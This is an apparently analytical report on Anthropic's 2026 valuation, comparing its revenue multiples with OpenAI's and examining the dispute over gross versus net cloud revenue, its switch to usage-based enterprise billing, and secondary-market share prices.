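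The run rate grew unevenly after that. An analyst in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* refers to a run rate of more than $65 billion in July, and Ehsan calculates about $71 billion for the end of September, a rise of at most 9 percent. In October alone it rose about 14 percent, to $81 billion. IANS's *AI firm Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO, reports $16.3 billion half-year revenue* (2026) reports that Anthropic warned in its filing that revenue growth would slow, and said of revenue itself that "we cannot assure you that it will continue to grow at all". Companies routinely include such warnings to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the third-quarter figures are better evidence of a slowdown than the warning.

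Anthropic's growth slowed after April, but its October run rate was still 2.7 times the April figure of $30 billion a year. An investor who assumed in April that sales would hold steady was therefore much too cautious. Extending the previous three months' growth of 46 percent per 30 days would have given a run rate of about $400 billion by the end of October.

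## The offers measured against revenue and against OpenAI

Anthropic's annualized revenue and the valuation investors offered rose by almost the same factor between February and April 2026. February's $380 billion valuation was 27.1 times that month's $14 billion run rate, and the $800 billion valuation offered in April was 26.7 times the $30 billion run rate of early April.

The comparison changes little under other reasonable assumptions. If the $800 billion was a pre-money figure, it should be compared with February's pre-money valuation of $350 billion, which was 25 times the run rate, and the multiple had risen a little. Both run rates were also slightly out of date. At 46 percent growth per 30 days, the run rate would have been about $33 billion by 14 April, making the multiple 24. If the $14 billion dated from the end of January, the same correction lowers February's multiple to 23.

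An investor could therefore have arrived at $800 billion without studying the company again, since February's multiple of 27.1 applied to $30 billion gives $814 billion. Beyond the revenue figures, the offers are evidence only that some investors still accepted that multiple for a company with twice the sales. That took judgment, because a multiple reflects expected growth and usually shrinks as a company gets larger. Anthropic's own multiple had fallen from 41 times annualized revenue in March 2025 to 33 times in September 2025 and 20 times in February 2026. Annualized revenue here is four times the revenue Anthropic later filed for the quarter of each round. The April offers come to 17 times on that measure, although most of that quarter's sales came after the offers.

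### What 27 times revenue assumes

The Next Web thought a multiple of 27 high but "not obviously irrational" for a company whose revenue doubled every few months. Whether it was rational depends on future profit, and a simple calculation shows how much profit the price required. Rolfes (2026), an analyst at the data company PitchBook, did one in *The S-1 Expected to Price AI* for the $965 billion valuation of May. With his discount rate and long-term growth rate, the sum for $800 billion runs as follows:

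1. An investor who wants a return of 12 percent a year needs the company to be worth $800 billion × 1.12⁴ = $1,259 billion after four years, in April 2030.
2. Suppose that free cash flow, the cash left after operating costs, taxes and investment, then grows by 3 percent a year forever. The company is worth 1.03 ÷ (0.12 − 0.03) = 11.4 times its yearly free cash flow, so it needs $110 billion a year.
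3. If a third of revenue ends up as free cash flow, which is within the range Rolfes assumes, revenue must be $330 billion a year.

That is eleven times the April run rate, or growth of 82 percent a year for four years. According to Rolfes, no software company had sustained a sevenfold rise in four years from a base as large as $50 billion.

The calculation overstates the growth Anthropic would need by assuming that a company growing by 82 percent a year would slow to 3 percent overnight. If buyers in 2030 would instead pay 25 times free cash flow, Anthropic would need only about $150 billion of revenue, which takes growth of 50 percent a year. The calculation also ignores the new shares that Anthropic would sell along the way to pay for computing, which makes its estimate of the required growth too low. Projections that Anthropic had shared with investors are closer to the 50 percent rate.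 They put 2028 revenue at $70 billion and cash flow at $17 billion, according to Patience (2026) in *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. Growth of 50 percent a year would bring the run rate to $67 billion by April 2028, while growth of 82 percent would bring it to about $100 billion. The revenue forecast soon looked low, since the run rate passed $65 billion in July 2026.

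The profit margin matters as much as the growth. If only 20 percent of revenue became free cash flow, the harsher path would support a valuation of $480 billion, even if sales reached the full $330 billion. Sacra's figures from the filing imply that computing and infrastructure took about 72 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first quarter of 2026. That left 28 percent for salaries and everything else, less than the 33 percent the scenario requires as free cash flow. The April bidders had to believe that computing and infrastructure costs would fall quickly relative to sales.

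*Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company spent about twice its revenue on computing in the first half of 2025 and 55 percent of its revenue a year later. The filing attributes the improvement to revenue growing faster than the cost of capacity that Anthropic had committed to in advance. Computing spending, which includes developing new models as well as serving customers, fell to 48 percent of revenue in the second quarter of 2026, then rose to 58 percent in the third, when Anthropic bought expensive short-term capacity. The scenario's assumptions about growth and margin therefore aren't independent. If growth had stalled, Anthropic would still have owed the committed costs and its margin would have fallen too, so the stall could have lowered the valuation both directly and through the margin.

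### OpenAI's funding round and its multiple

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, is the natural company to compare with Anthropic. It sells similar products, it was also private, and it had closed a funding round two weeks before the offers became public. Some reports put that round at $110 billion in February and others at $122 billion in March, but they describe one round at two stages. On 27 February, OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) announced $50 billion from Amazon and $30 billion each from Nvidia and SoftBank, and said that more investors would probably join. On 31 March, OpenAI (2026) announced that the round had closed. The pre-money valuation had not changed:

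$730 billion + $110 billion = $840 billion (27 February)

$730 billion + $122 billion = $852 billion (31 March)

The Next Web's *OpenAI closes record $122 billion round at $852 billion valuation* (2026) reports that the extra $12 billion came from a broader group, including $3 billion from individuals who invested through banks. OpenAI described the $122 billion as "committed capital", but Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026) reports that $35 billion of Amazon's money depended on OpenAI going public or reaching a technological milestone. Without that $35 billion, the post-money valuation is $817 billion. Amazon and Nvidia also had a commercial interest in OpenAI, which buys their computing and chips. OpenAI's price is still firmer evidence than the April offers to Anthropic, because OpenAI and its investors had agreed to it.

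OpenAI's revenue that spring is known to within about a tenth. The Information reported annualized revenue of $25 billion at the end of February, up from $21.4 billion at the end of 2025. OpenAI announced on 31 March that it was making $2 billion a month, or $24 billion a year. The Decoder's *OpenAI tripled revenue to $5.7 billion in Q1* later reported the first-quarter figure from documents for shareholders. A run rate that climbed steadily from $21.4 billion to $24 billion would produce almost exactly $5.7 billion in a quarter, so the first-quarter figure fits OpenAI's number slightly better than The Information's. The $852 billion valuation was 34 times revenue at $25 billion and 36 times at $24 billion. The comparisons below use $25 billion, which is more favorable to OpenAI.

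OpenAI's multiple was higher than the one in the April offers, although its revenue was growing more slowly, by about 8 percent per 30 days compared with Anthropic's 46 percent. At OpenAI's multiple, Anthropic would have been worth about $1.02 trillion on its $30 billion run rate. This is the simplest argument that $800 billion was a low price. It holds only if OpenAI's price was right and the two revenue figures were comparable, and people were disputing both in the week of the offers.

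### Whether OpenAI was worth its price

OpenAI said in March that ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users and over 50 million subscribers, and that its web visits and mobile sessions were six times those of the next largest AI app. Most of those users paid nothing, which left room to earn more from them, and an advertising trial had reached $100 million in annualized revenue in under six weeks. OpenAI was also growing in coding, Anthropic's strongest market, where its Codex tool had over 2 million weekly users, five times as many as three months earlier.

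OpenAI also had more computing capacity. It told investors in April that it had secured 8 gigawatts, a level it claimed Anthropic would not reach until the end of 2027. Anthropic was suffering outages at the time, and a person involved in OpenAI's infrastructure told the Financial Times, in an article reproduced by The Irish Times, that "even if our model is less good, we can just serve it". This was a serious advantage, because a company loses sales when it cannot serve its customers.

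OpenAI also had an ambitious forecast of more than $280 billion in revenue in 2030, according to a February report (Ghaffary, 2026, *OpenAI forecasts its revenue will top $280 billion in 2030*). Even that would not quite have been enough in the harsher scenario above, in which a valuation of $852 billion requires about $117 billion of free cash flow in 2030. That is 42 percent of $280 billion, well above the margin Rolfes considered realistic for Anthropic at a similar valuation.

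The Financial Times article was mostly about investors who doubted the price. They worried that by turning towards business customers and programmers, OpenAI was exposing itself to competition from Anthropic and a resurgent Google. One early backer asked why a company with a billion users and rapid growth was talking about enterprise and code at all, and called it "deeply unfocused". The article reported that OpenAI had closed its video service, Sora, lost a planned $1 billion investment from Disney as a result, dropped a data center project in Britain, and spent low hundreds of millions of dollars on a technology talk show. Jai Das of the investment firm Sapphire Ventures, which had not invested in either company, compared OpenAI to Netscape, the early internet company that Microsoft overtook.

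Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, replied that any suggestion that investors did not support the strategy "defies the facts". She said the round had been oversubscribed and the money gave the company a lot of flexibility. The critics were a handful of mostly unnamed people, at least one of whom also owned part of Anthropic, whereas more than 25 large investors had just put money in, though investors can have doubts and still buy. The investor who wanted OpenAI to list at $1.2 trillion or more wanted a gain of at least 41 percent. A 41 percent gain would take three years at the 12 percent a year used above, and OpenAI was preparing to list as early as that year, so some investors evidently wanted much more than 12 percent. A bidder who wanted the same 41 percent from Anthropic at $800 billion would have needed it to list at about $1.13 trillion.

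OpenAI's costs, which became public later, strengthen the doubts. Its operating loss for the first quarter was $9.3 billion. The Decoder's *OpenAI burned through $1.22 per dollar earned* reports that it lost $1.22 for every dollar of revenue even without stock-based pay and some other large items. Anthropic's operating loss for the whole first half, calculated from Sacra's figures, was about $0.7 billion. Given that gap, it is hard to see why a dollar of OpenAI's revenue should have been worth more than a dollar of Anthropic's, unless OpenAI's spending would lead to much faster growth later. The difference in multiples may therefore mean that OpenAI was expensive rather than that Anthropic was cheap.

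### The dispute over cloud sales

On Sunday 12 April, two days before the first report of the offers, OpenAI's new chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, told staff in a memo that Anthropic was overstating its run rate by roughly $8 billion. The memo leaked, and Axios' *OpenAI rips Anthropic, distances itself from Microsoft* (2026) quoted her calling the figure "inflated". Gizmodo calculated that subtracting the $8 billion would leave Anthropic at $22 billion, behind OpenAI's $24 billion instead of well ahead.

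Dresser's complaint was about sales through other companies. Customers can buy Claude directly from Anthropic or through the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which keep part of the payment. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026) gives the example of a customer who pays $100 through a cloud provider. Anthropic reports gross, so it records the full $100 as revenue and the provider's cut as an expense. A company that reports net would record only what it keeps. OpenAI reports net for certain sales through Microsoft, and Patience puts OpenAI's share of those sales at about 20 cents per dollar.

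American accounting rules allow both treatments, depending on which company is the principal in a sale. Francine McKenna, an accounting professor, told Axios that this depends on who controls the customer relationship and is ultimately responsible for delivering the product, and that two companies with the same business model can reach different answers. A person close to Anthropic told the Financial Times that the company regards itself as the principal and the cloud companies as its distribution channel. OpenAI treats Microsoft as the principal. *Anthropic, First Read* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that the registration statement keeps the gross method.

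The filing also offers a check on Dresser's $8 billion figure. EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026) reports that cloud marketplaces supplied 48 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11 percent in 2023. If the share was the same in early April, marketplaces accounted for $14.4 billion of the $30 billion run rate, and the cloud companies would have had to keep 56 percent of those sales to receive $8 billion. A source familiar with Anthropic's finances told Axios in September that net reporting would lower the company's revenue by about 6 to 10 percent. That is $1.8 billion to $3 billion of the April run rate, which implies that the cloud companies kept roughly 12 to 21 percent of marketplace sales.

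The anonymous source may have wanted to protect Anthropic, and Dresser wanted to win customers from it, but the lower estimate is much more plausible. If cloud providers took a 20 percent cut, Anthropic would have needed $40 billion of sales through them to overstate its revenue by $8 billion, and its entire run rate was $30 billion. Dresser was right that the method made Anthropic look bigger relative to OpenAI, but she probably exaggerated the effect about threefold.

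On a net basis, Anthropic's April run rate was $27 billion to $28.2 billion, which made an $800 billion valuation 28 to 30 times revenue instead of 27. Dresser's figure would make the multiple 36. Using net revenue barely changes the comparison with February, because it lowers revenue in both months. If the cloud companies took 16 percent and the share of sales made through them rose by ten percentage points between February and April, gross reporting would have exaggerated the growth by less than 2 percent.

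The choice of method also does not change what the company earns. If the cloud provider keeps $20 of a $100 sale and computing costs $50, Anthropic has $30 left under either method. That is a margin of 30 percent on the $100 of revenue reported gross, or 37.5 percent on the $80 reported net. An investor who values the cash should pay the same either way. A valuation can mislead, however, if it applies a multiple from a company that reports net to revenue that another company reports gross, as the $1.02 trillion figure above does.

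### The two companies on the same basis

The two companies can be compared by restating either Anthropic's revenue as net or OpenAI's as gross. Events in October give a rough idea of how much restating OpenAI's revenue would change it. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, put OpenAI's figure at $50 billion instead of the $70 billion in earlier reports. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Adding It Up*, relayed the Financial Times' explanation that investors had grossed up OpenAI's revenue to match Anthropic's method. Their adjustment added 40 percent. The same adjustment in the spring would have raised OpenAI's revenue from $25 billion to $35 billion and lowered its multiple from 34 to 24.

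That 40 percent is unreliable for April, since OpenAI's mix of sales may have changed over the summer. Dong (2026), summarizing a Bloomberg report for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, writes that investors who tried the conversion concluded they lacked the information to do it accurately. The table uses the 40 percent figure anyway, because leaving out OpenAI's partner sales would also amount to an estimate. The last column shows what Anthropic would have been worth at OpenAI's multiple.

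| Basis | Anthropic at $800 billion | OpenAI at $852 billion | Anthropic at OpenAI's multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run rates as reported | 27 times $30 billion | 34 times $25 billion | $1,020 billion |
| Both net | 28–30 times $27–28.2 billion | 34 times $25 billion | $920–960 billion |
| Both gross | 27 times $30 billion | 24 times $35 billion | $730 billion |
| Anthropic's run rate less Dresser's $8 billion | 36 times $22 billion | 34 times $25 billion | $750 billion |
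| First-quarter revenue × 4 | 42 times $18.9 billion | 37 times $22.8 billion | $710 billion |

The net and gross rows give different results because the two companies keep such different shares of a partner's sale. Net reporting removes about 80 cents of each dollar that Microsoft collects for OpenAI's models, but only 12 to 21 cents of each dollar that Anthropic's partners collect. Net revenue is in principle the better guide to value, since shareholders never receive the partner's cut. But the two companies' net revenues are not directly comparable, because Microsoft probably bears the computing costs of its sales of OpenAI's models. That would make OpenAI's 20 cents almost pure profit, while Anthropic must pay for computing out of the roughly 80 cents it keeps.

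Aswath Damodaran, a finance professor at New York University, told Bloomberg that either method was acceptable if a company used it consistently, and compared the fixation on run rates to studying a kindergartner's report card. He thought investors should ask how much these companies must eventually sell to cover their spending and justify their valuations. Valuing Anthropic at the same multiples of revenue as OpenAI gives a range of $710 billion to $1,020 billion, which includes the $800 billion offers, but doesn't show how much Anthropic must eventually sell. The lowest figure, based on first-quarter revenue, doesn't account for Anthropic growing several times as fast as OpenAI.

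## The switch to usage-based billing for large customers

On 14 April 2026, the day of the first report about the offers, The Information reported that Anthropic was replacing its flat fee per employee with usage-based billing for large business customers. Anthropic had introduced the policy in November 2025 and was moving existing customers to it as their contracts came up for renewal. For investors, the change meant that Anthropic could earn more revenue from the same number of employees at a customer, but the customer could also cut its spending more easily.

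### The old terms and the new ones

The change applied to Claude Enterprise, a plan for large organizations that includes the Claude chat application, Claude Code and Cowork, an agent for office work. Under the old terms, described in Anthropic's *Claude Code and new admin controls for business plans* (2025), a company bought a standard or premium seat for each user, and only premium seats included Claude Code. Seats came with "enough usage for a typical workday", and users who needed more could continue at API rates, the prices that software developers pay, if their employer allowed it. Customers had paid up to $200 a month per user, according to Fredrik Filipsson, whose firm Redress Compliance helps businesses negotiate software contracts, as reported in PYMNTS's *Anthropic Switches to Usage-Based Billing for Enterprise Customers*.

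The new seat costs $20 a month and gives access to all three products but includes no usage. Customers pay API rates for every token, as Anthropic's *How am I billed for my Enterprise plan?* explains. A token is a short piece of text that the model reads or writes. For Opus 4.8, which Anthropic released after the April offers, the rates were $5 per million tokens read and $25 per million written, according to the software vendor tl;dv.

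Some early coverage treated the change as new in April. Gizmodo corrected its article *Anthropic Hiked the Price for Power Users Amid Complaints Its Model Is Getting Worse* on 17 April, after an Anthropic spokesperson dated the change to November. Gizmodo also checked archived copies of Anthropic's help page, which mentioned usage-based plans by January and applied them to all new Enterprise customers by February. The single $20 seat also dates from February. Anthropic began selling the Enterprise plan on its website on 12 February, the day it announced the Series G round, and Anthropic's *Claude Enterprise, now available self-serve* (2026) described the pricing as a "seat-plus-usage model". The terms were therefore available to investors two months before the offers became public.

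*Anthropic shifts enterprise billing to token-based pricing* (Tarre, 2026) describes terms that conflict with Anthropic's own pages. It lists seat prices of $20 for technical staff and $10 for business users, and reports that customers must commit to a monthly sum based on Anthropic's estimate of their use. The two prices probably come from an earlier version of the usage-based plan, which had separate seats with and without Claude Code. Anthropic's help pages do not mention a compulsory commitment, though some negotiated contracts may include one.

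Smaller organizations kept flat fees because the change did not apply to the Team plan, which allows up to 150 seats. Anthropic had lowered that plan's prices in January, to $20 a month for a standard seat and $100 for a premium seat with annual billing (*Updates to Claude Team*, 2026).

### What a company pays

Take a company with 200 users, too many for the Team plan. For the old premium seat, the example uses the reported maximum of $200, and for the old standard seat it borrows the Team plan's $20. The new charges rest on three figures for actual use:

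- 100 light users do not write code. In the registration statement, such users average under $75 a month, as Rijo (2026), in *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*, reports. The example takes $75, including the seat fee.
- 80 typical programmers use $200 of tokens each. Morph, a software vendor, quotes Anthropic's documentation as putting the average for Claude Code at $150 to $250 a month.
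- 20 heavy users use $1,200 of tokens each. Willison (2026), in *I think Anthropic and OpenAI have found product-market fit*, calculated that his own use of Claude Code over 30 days would have cost that much at API rates. He called himself "a moderately heavy user".

| Users | Old fee each | Old monthly bill | New charge each | New monthly bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 light | $20 | $2,000 | $75 | $7,500 |
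| 80 typical | $200 | $16,000 | $220 | $17,600 |
| 20 heavy | $200 | $4,000 | $1,220 | $24,400 |
| Whole company | | $22,000 | | $49,500 |

The bill rises to 2.25 times its previous amount. Heavy users, who make up a tenth of the staff, cause three quarters of the increase and now account for half the bill.

The old bill may be too low, because heavy users could use up their allowance and continue at API rates. If half of their usage fell outside the allowance, each would have cost $800 a month under the old terms, and the switch would raise the company's bill by 46 percent, from $34,000 to $49,500. Filipsson estimated that heavy users' costs would double or triple. For someone who had paid a flat $200, that means $380 to $580 of tokens a month, much less than Willison used.

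Some customers would save money, because the new terms cost less than a $200 premium seat for anyone who uses less than $180 of tokens a month. A company that had bought premium seats for everybody was overpaying for its light users.

### Why Anthropic stopped charging a flat fee

A chat assistant uses tokens to answer each question, while a coding agent uses them at every step as it reads files, writes code, runs tests and corrects its mistakes, sometimes for hours. Usage therefore varies much more between light and heavy users than it did for chat, and a flat fee that suits the average user undercharges the heavy ones.

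Whether Anthropic lost money on them depends on what the tokens cost to produce. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) puts the cost of serving customers at $2.4 billion in the first half of 2026, about 15 percent of revenue. At that ratio, Willison's $1,200 of tokens cost Anthropic about $180. He paid $100 for an individual subscription, so Anthropic lost money on him. On a $200 Enterprise seat, it would have roughly broken even on him and lost money only on people who used Claude more than he did. The tokens may have cost Anthropic even less, since part of that revenue came from subscribers who got their tokens at a discount.

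Direct losses were therefore probably not the main reason for the switch. Computing capacity was short that spring, so Anthropic could not sell the capacity that flat-fee customers used to someone paying the full API rate. Serving a user like Willison could cost it up to $1,200 in lost sales. Usage-based billing also reduces demand, because employers who pay for every token have a reason to discourage waste. In May, Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing until May 2029, according to a SpaceX filing that Willison quotes. That is $15 billion a year, half of Anthropic's April run rate. Anthropic said the extra capacity would let it raise customers' usage limits.

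Under the new terms, customers also pay for price increases immediately. Anthropic released Opus 4.7 on 16 April, and Willison estimates that it cost about 1.4 times as much to use as Opus 4.6, after accounting for a change in how the model divides text into tokens.

### Customers' complaints and rivals' prices

On 7 March, five weeks before the news, a technology manager at a mid-size company complained on Reddit that the company had passed 150 users and had to move from the Team plan to Enterprise. Employees used hundreds of dollars of tokens within hours, and nobody had warned the company about the new billing, according to AI Productivity's *Anthropic's Enterprise Jump to API Pricing Hits Teams at 150 Users*. This is a single anonymous post, but the published terms would produce that result. Several IT executives told The Information that they were watching for substantially higher bills.

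Anthropic's spokesperson told Gizmodo that under the new structure "light users don't create waste and heavy users don't hit walls". The claim about light users is fair, as the $200 seats show, but heavy users avoid walls only if their employer sets no spending limit. Administrators can cap spending for the organization or for each person, and Anthropic's billing page describes a display of how many users a limit has currently locked out. The spokesperson did not address the main complaint, which was about cost.

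In late May, Willison argued that the stories about Uber's and Microsoft's trouble with AI costs were overblown. Uber had set its budget in 2025, before coding agents became so useful, and Microsoft also wanted its engineers to use its own product. He took the complaints as a sign that customers found the price painful but would pay it. But Uber's chief operating officer, Andrew Macdonald, said on a podcast that it was hard to connect the company's use of Claude Code with more useful features for its customers, which made the spending harder to justify. Anthropic's second-quarter revenue was 2.4 times its first-quarter revenue, which supports Willison's reading for customers as a whole. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) also cites data from the payments company Ramp showing that Anthropic passed OpenAI in business customers for the first time in April.

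Customers who disliked the new terms had few alternatives, because Anthropic's main rivals charged in much the same way. OpenAI tied the price of its coding tool Codex to tokens on 2 April for new Enterprise customers and several other plans, and on 23 April for existing Enterprise customers. Willison found that the charges matched OpenAI's API prices. Anthropic made its switch less abruptly, letting customers keep the old terms until renewal. Google measures use of its Gemini models by the computing required, and the AI company Cohere had long charged by consumption, according to Forrester's *Anthropic’s Pricing Shift Puts AI Consumption Risk Back On Customers*. Forrester regards the earlier flat fees as an introductory offer that was never going to last. Anthropic was therefore unlikely to lose many customers over the billing method, although they could still use less of Claude or choose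 a cheaper model.

### Higher revenue that customers can cut

For a company like the one in the example, the switch raises Anthropic's revenue without raising its costs, if employees keep working as before. At 15 cents of computing per dollar of tokens, serving all 200 users costs about $6,800 a month. Anthropic's margin is therefore 69 percent on the old bill and 86 percent on the new one.

Guaranteed revenue falls, however. Under a one-year contract on the old terms, the company owed $22,000 every month whether or not anyone used Claude. On the new terms it is committed only to the seat fees of $4,000 a month. If its administrator limits each person to $500 of tokens a month, the bill drops 28 percent, from $49,500 to $35,500, without any negotiation with Anthropic.

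Even after that cut, the company pays 61 percent more than under the old terms, so the switch probably made Anthropic more valuable. If an investor valued the old bill at the April multiple of 27, this customer would be worth more on the new bill at any multiple above 12. A somewhat lower multiple is still reasonable. Kahn reports that about 80 percent of first-half revenue came from business customers who paid by consumption and whose contracts let them reduce usage or leave with little or no notice. Rolfes, the PitchBook analyst, told Morningstar that the revenue "looks repeatable but not necessarily contractual". Anthropic has tried to make this revenue more secure by offering discounted tokens to customers who commit to a minimum spend over several years.

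More efficient models are a further risk. Anthropic's filing says that Claude Opus 5.5 reduced customers' costs per task by about 40 percent compared with Opus 5. Under usage-based billing, customers keep that saving, which Anthropic would have kept under a flat fee, and they have to run two thirds more tasks for Anthropic's revenue to recover.

Customers can also move their work to a rival as soon as they prefer its models. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) links the third-quarter slowdown partly to users' dislike of several Opus models and to the strength of OpenAI's Astra. Mowshowitz has no customer data to prove this, but under usage-based billing such a change in preference could affect revenue within weeks.

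### How much of the April run rate came from the switch

Anthropic announced the $30 billion run rate eight days before The Information's report but about five months after introducing the new terms, so some of the rise from $9 billion could reflect the switch.

The switch had probably had little effect on revenue from existing customers by April 2026. Premium seats had gone on sale only on 20 August 2025, so a company that signed a one-year contract for them would not renew until late August 2026. Other customers had older contracts that came up for renewal sooner. But even if flat-fee Enterprise seats had supplied a quarter of the $9 billion, and every one of those customers had switched by April and paid 2.25 times as much, that would have added $2.8 billion, or 13 percent of the $21 billion rise. The effect on revenue from new customers is harder to estimate, because nobody knows how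 much those who joined after November would have bought at a flat fee. The remaining renewals gave the bidders a reason to expect more revenue from existing customers.

The later filings do not isolate the effect of the switch, because they divide revenue into usage fees and subscriptions, and the subscription figure combines businesses with individuals. If renewals had moved a lot of revenue from subscriptions to usage fees, the share from usage fees should have risen during 2026. Instead, combining Kahn's first-half figure with Sacra's nine-month figures gives a share of about 78 percent in the third quarter, slightly below the 80 percent of the first half. This decline is only weak evidence that the switch had a small effect, because faster growth in individual subscriptions, or the price cuts and discounts of that quarter, could have hidden a shift.

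## Prices on the secondary market

In the second half of April 2026, people who dealt in existing Anthropic shares described the company as worth about $1 trillion, well above the $800 billion in the reported offers. Anthropic was not selling new shares, so anyone who wanted a stake had to find an employee or early investor willing to sell. Unlike the offers, some of these prices came from completed sales, but few shares changed hands, and Anthropic had warned that it would not recognize sales it had not approved.

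### How private shares change hands

A shareholder can list shares for sale on a platform such as Forge or Hiive, or ask a broker such as Rainmaker Securities to find a buyer. Caplight tracks prices across this market and also lets investors trade. Once the buyer and seller agree on a price, the company usually has to approve the transfer. It may also have a right of first refusal, which lets it buy the shares itself on the same terms. *Q2 2026 US VC Secondary Market Watch* (Zheng and Wilkins, 2026) cites Forge data showing that companies have used this right about 18 percent of the time on average since 2019. The company's decision can take 90 days or longer, so a sale priced in April might not have closed until July.

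Instead of buying shares directly, many buyers go through a pooled vehicle, a company that exists to hold one business's shares for a group of investors. Only the vehicle appears in the business's shareholder records, so only its purchase needs approval. Investors can then trade stakes in the vehicle among themselves. Vehicles can also be layered, with a second owning part of the first and a third owning part of the second. On Caplight, single-layer vehicles accounted for more trading value than direct purchases in the first half of 2026, according to Zheng and Wilkins.

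Each layer can charge fees. Suppose a vehicle buys shares at $600 each and charges its investors 5 percent at the start and 20 percent of any profit. An investor pays $630 a share. If the shares later sell for $800, the vehicle keeps $40 of its $200 profit and the investor receives $760. That is a gain of 21 percent, compared with 33 percent for a direct buyer. Someone who invests through a second vehicle on the same terms pays $661.50 and gains 11 percent. The fees also make reported prices harder to compare, because one buyer may report $600 and another $661.50 for the same share, a 10 percent difference in the implied valuation.

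Anthropic objected to much of this trade. On 11 February, Anthropic (2026) warned that its bylaws restrict transfers of preferred and common stock, and that any sale without its board's approval is void. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Warns Investors to Avoid Certain Secondary Markets* (2026) reported that on 12 May the company added the names of eight firms it said were offering shares without authorization. Forge and Hiive were on the list. Quartz (2026) noted that the company also barred pooled vehicles from holding its stock. Axios' *Anthropic raises alarm over secondary share sales* (2026) pointed out that some people who thought they owned Anthropic shares might therefore own nothing.

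By mid-July, Anthropic had removed seven of the eight names. Zheng and Wilkins thought Anthropic was unlikely to cancel shares held by existing vehicles, because the legal work would be arduous. They expected it to screen new buyers more strictly instead. If they were right, people who bought into new vehicles or through several layers faced the most risk in April.

### How one trade becomes a valuation

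At the end of April, Forge Global's *How to invest in Anthropic pre-IPO* gave a price of $264.57 a share and a valuation of $387.97 billion. Dividing the second figure by the first gives 1.466 billion shares, the same number that the February round implies. Now suppose that an employee sells 10,000 shares at $682 each:

$682 × 1.466 billion shares = $1.0 trillion

The buyer paid $6.8 million for 0.0007 percent of the company, which implies a valuation of $1 trillion. At $469 a share, the implied valuation would have been $688 billion. Both calculations are correct, but they assume that the other 99.9993 percent could also be sold at the same price.

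Trading in Anthropic was small compared with the valuations it produced. Zheng and Wilkins collected trades in American startups for the year up to June 2026 from platforms, brokers and data providers. Excluding tender offers and adjusting for double counting, they found about $10.6 billion in trades across all companies, roughly 1 percent of the value of a single $1 trillion company. Caplight accounted for $4.7 billion of the raw data, with 42 percent of that in its five most traded companies. Even if that 42 percent had all been Anthropic, its trades on Caplight would have totaled about $2 billion for the year. Many private sales go unrecorded, so the true volume was larger by an unknown amount.

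### The April prices

Caplight valued Anthropic at $688 billion in mid-April, up 75 percent in three months, according to The American Bazaar. Business Insider reported the much higher figures nine days later, in an article that The Next Web's *Anthropic reportedly hits $1 trillion implied valuation on secondary markets* (2026) summarized on 23 April. The last column of the table shows each valuation divided by 1.466 billion shares.

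| Who gave the figure | Implied valuation | What it describes | Price per share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caplight | $688 billion | The platform's own valuation | $469 |
| Glen Anderson, Rainmaker Securities | $960 billion | Shares that a seller had just offered him | $655 |
| Kelly Rodriques, chief executive of Forge | About $1 trillion | The general level of the market | $682 |
| Jesse Leimgruber, a holder of Anthropic shares | $1.05 trillion | A bid from a "very prominent growth fund" | $716 |
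| Ken Sawyer, Saints Capital | $1.15 trillion | One shareholder's asking price | $784 |

Anderson's account is the best evidence that people were buying shares at a valuation close to $1 trillion. He said that such a price would have been "unthinkable" a month earlier, but that competing buyers were now taking the shares within hours. The $1.15 trillion figure is the weakest evidence, since a shareholder can ask any price. Leimgruber owned shares, so he stood to gain if people believed that a fund would buy at a $1.05 trillion valuation.

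If both the $960 billion shares and the $1.05 trillion bid were available, a dealer could have bought at the lower price, sold at the higher one and made 9 percent. On a stock exchange, that gap would close within moments. It may have lasted here because the deals differed in size, fees or legal form, because the two sides did not know about each other, or because the bid was never firm. In any of these cases, a single "secondary price" for Anthropic would be misleading, and a range of $950 billion to $1.05 trillion describes late April more fairly.

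The implied valuation rose 45 percent in nine days, from $688 billion to $1 trillion. Different methods may explain some of the increase, but the mid-April level was probably accurate. Augment, another platform, estimated that Anthropic's share price rose 92 percent in the second quarter, to an implied valuation of about $1.4 trillion. After adjusting for the shares Anthropic issued in May, this implies a valuation of about $650 billion at the end of March, which is consistent with the mid-April level. However, Augment bases its prices partly on Caplight's data, so the two estimates are not fully independent.

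The press reported the $800 billion offers between the two readings, and sellers could then cite them to ask for more, so the $1 trillion price is not independent support for the offers. Caplight's $688 billion figure is at least partly independent, because it appeared in the Business Insider article that first reported the offers and so reflects earlier trading. It suggests that the offers were about 16 percent above what people were already paying for small blocks of existing shares.

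Revenue growth may also have raised the price. If Anthropic's run rate kept growing at 46 percent per 30 days after 6 April, it was about $37 billion by 23 April, and $1 trillion was 27 times that. The same correction gives multiples of 23 for the February round and 24 for the offers. On these estimates, late-April buyers paid a somewhat higher multiple, but sales growth accounted for most of the increase from $380 billion to $1 trillion.

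OpenAI's shares were much less popular. They traded on Forge at an implied valuation of about $880 billion, only 3 percent above the $852 billion of its latest round. The Next Web cites Caplight's count of five sellers for every buyer in the first quarter, whereas buyers had outnumbered sellers at the end of 2025. Anderson called interest "tepid" and said bids were often below the last round's price. At those bids, OpenAI's valuation was below $852 billion, and Anthropic's lead over it was larger than the two Forge figures imply.

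### Forge's two prices for Anthropic

Rodriques said that Anthropic was "hovering around the $1 trillion mark" at a time when the price published by his own company, Forge Global, valued it at less than $400 billion. His figure is 2.6 times the valuation implied by Forge's price, which was $264.57 a share on 30 April, a week after his remark became public. That price is 2 percent above the $259.14 that investors paid in February.

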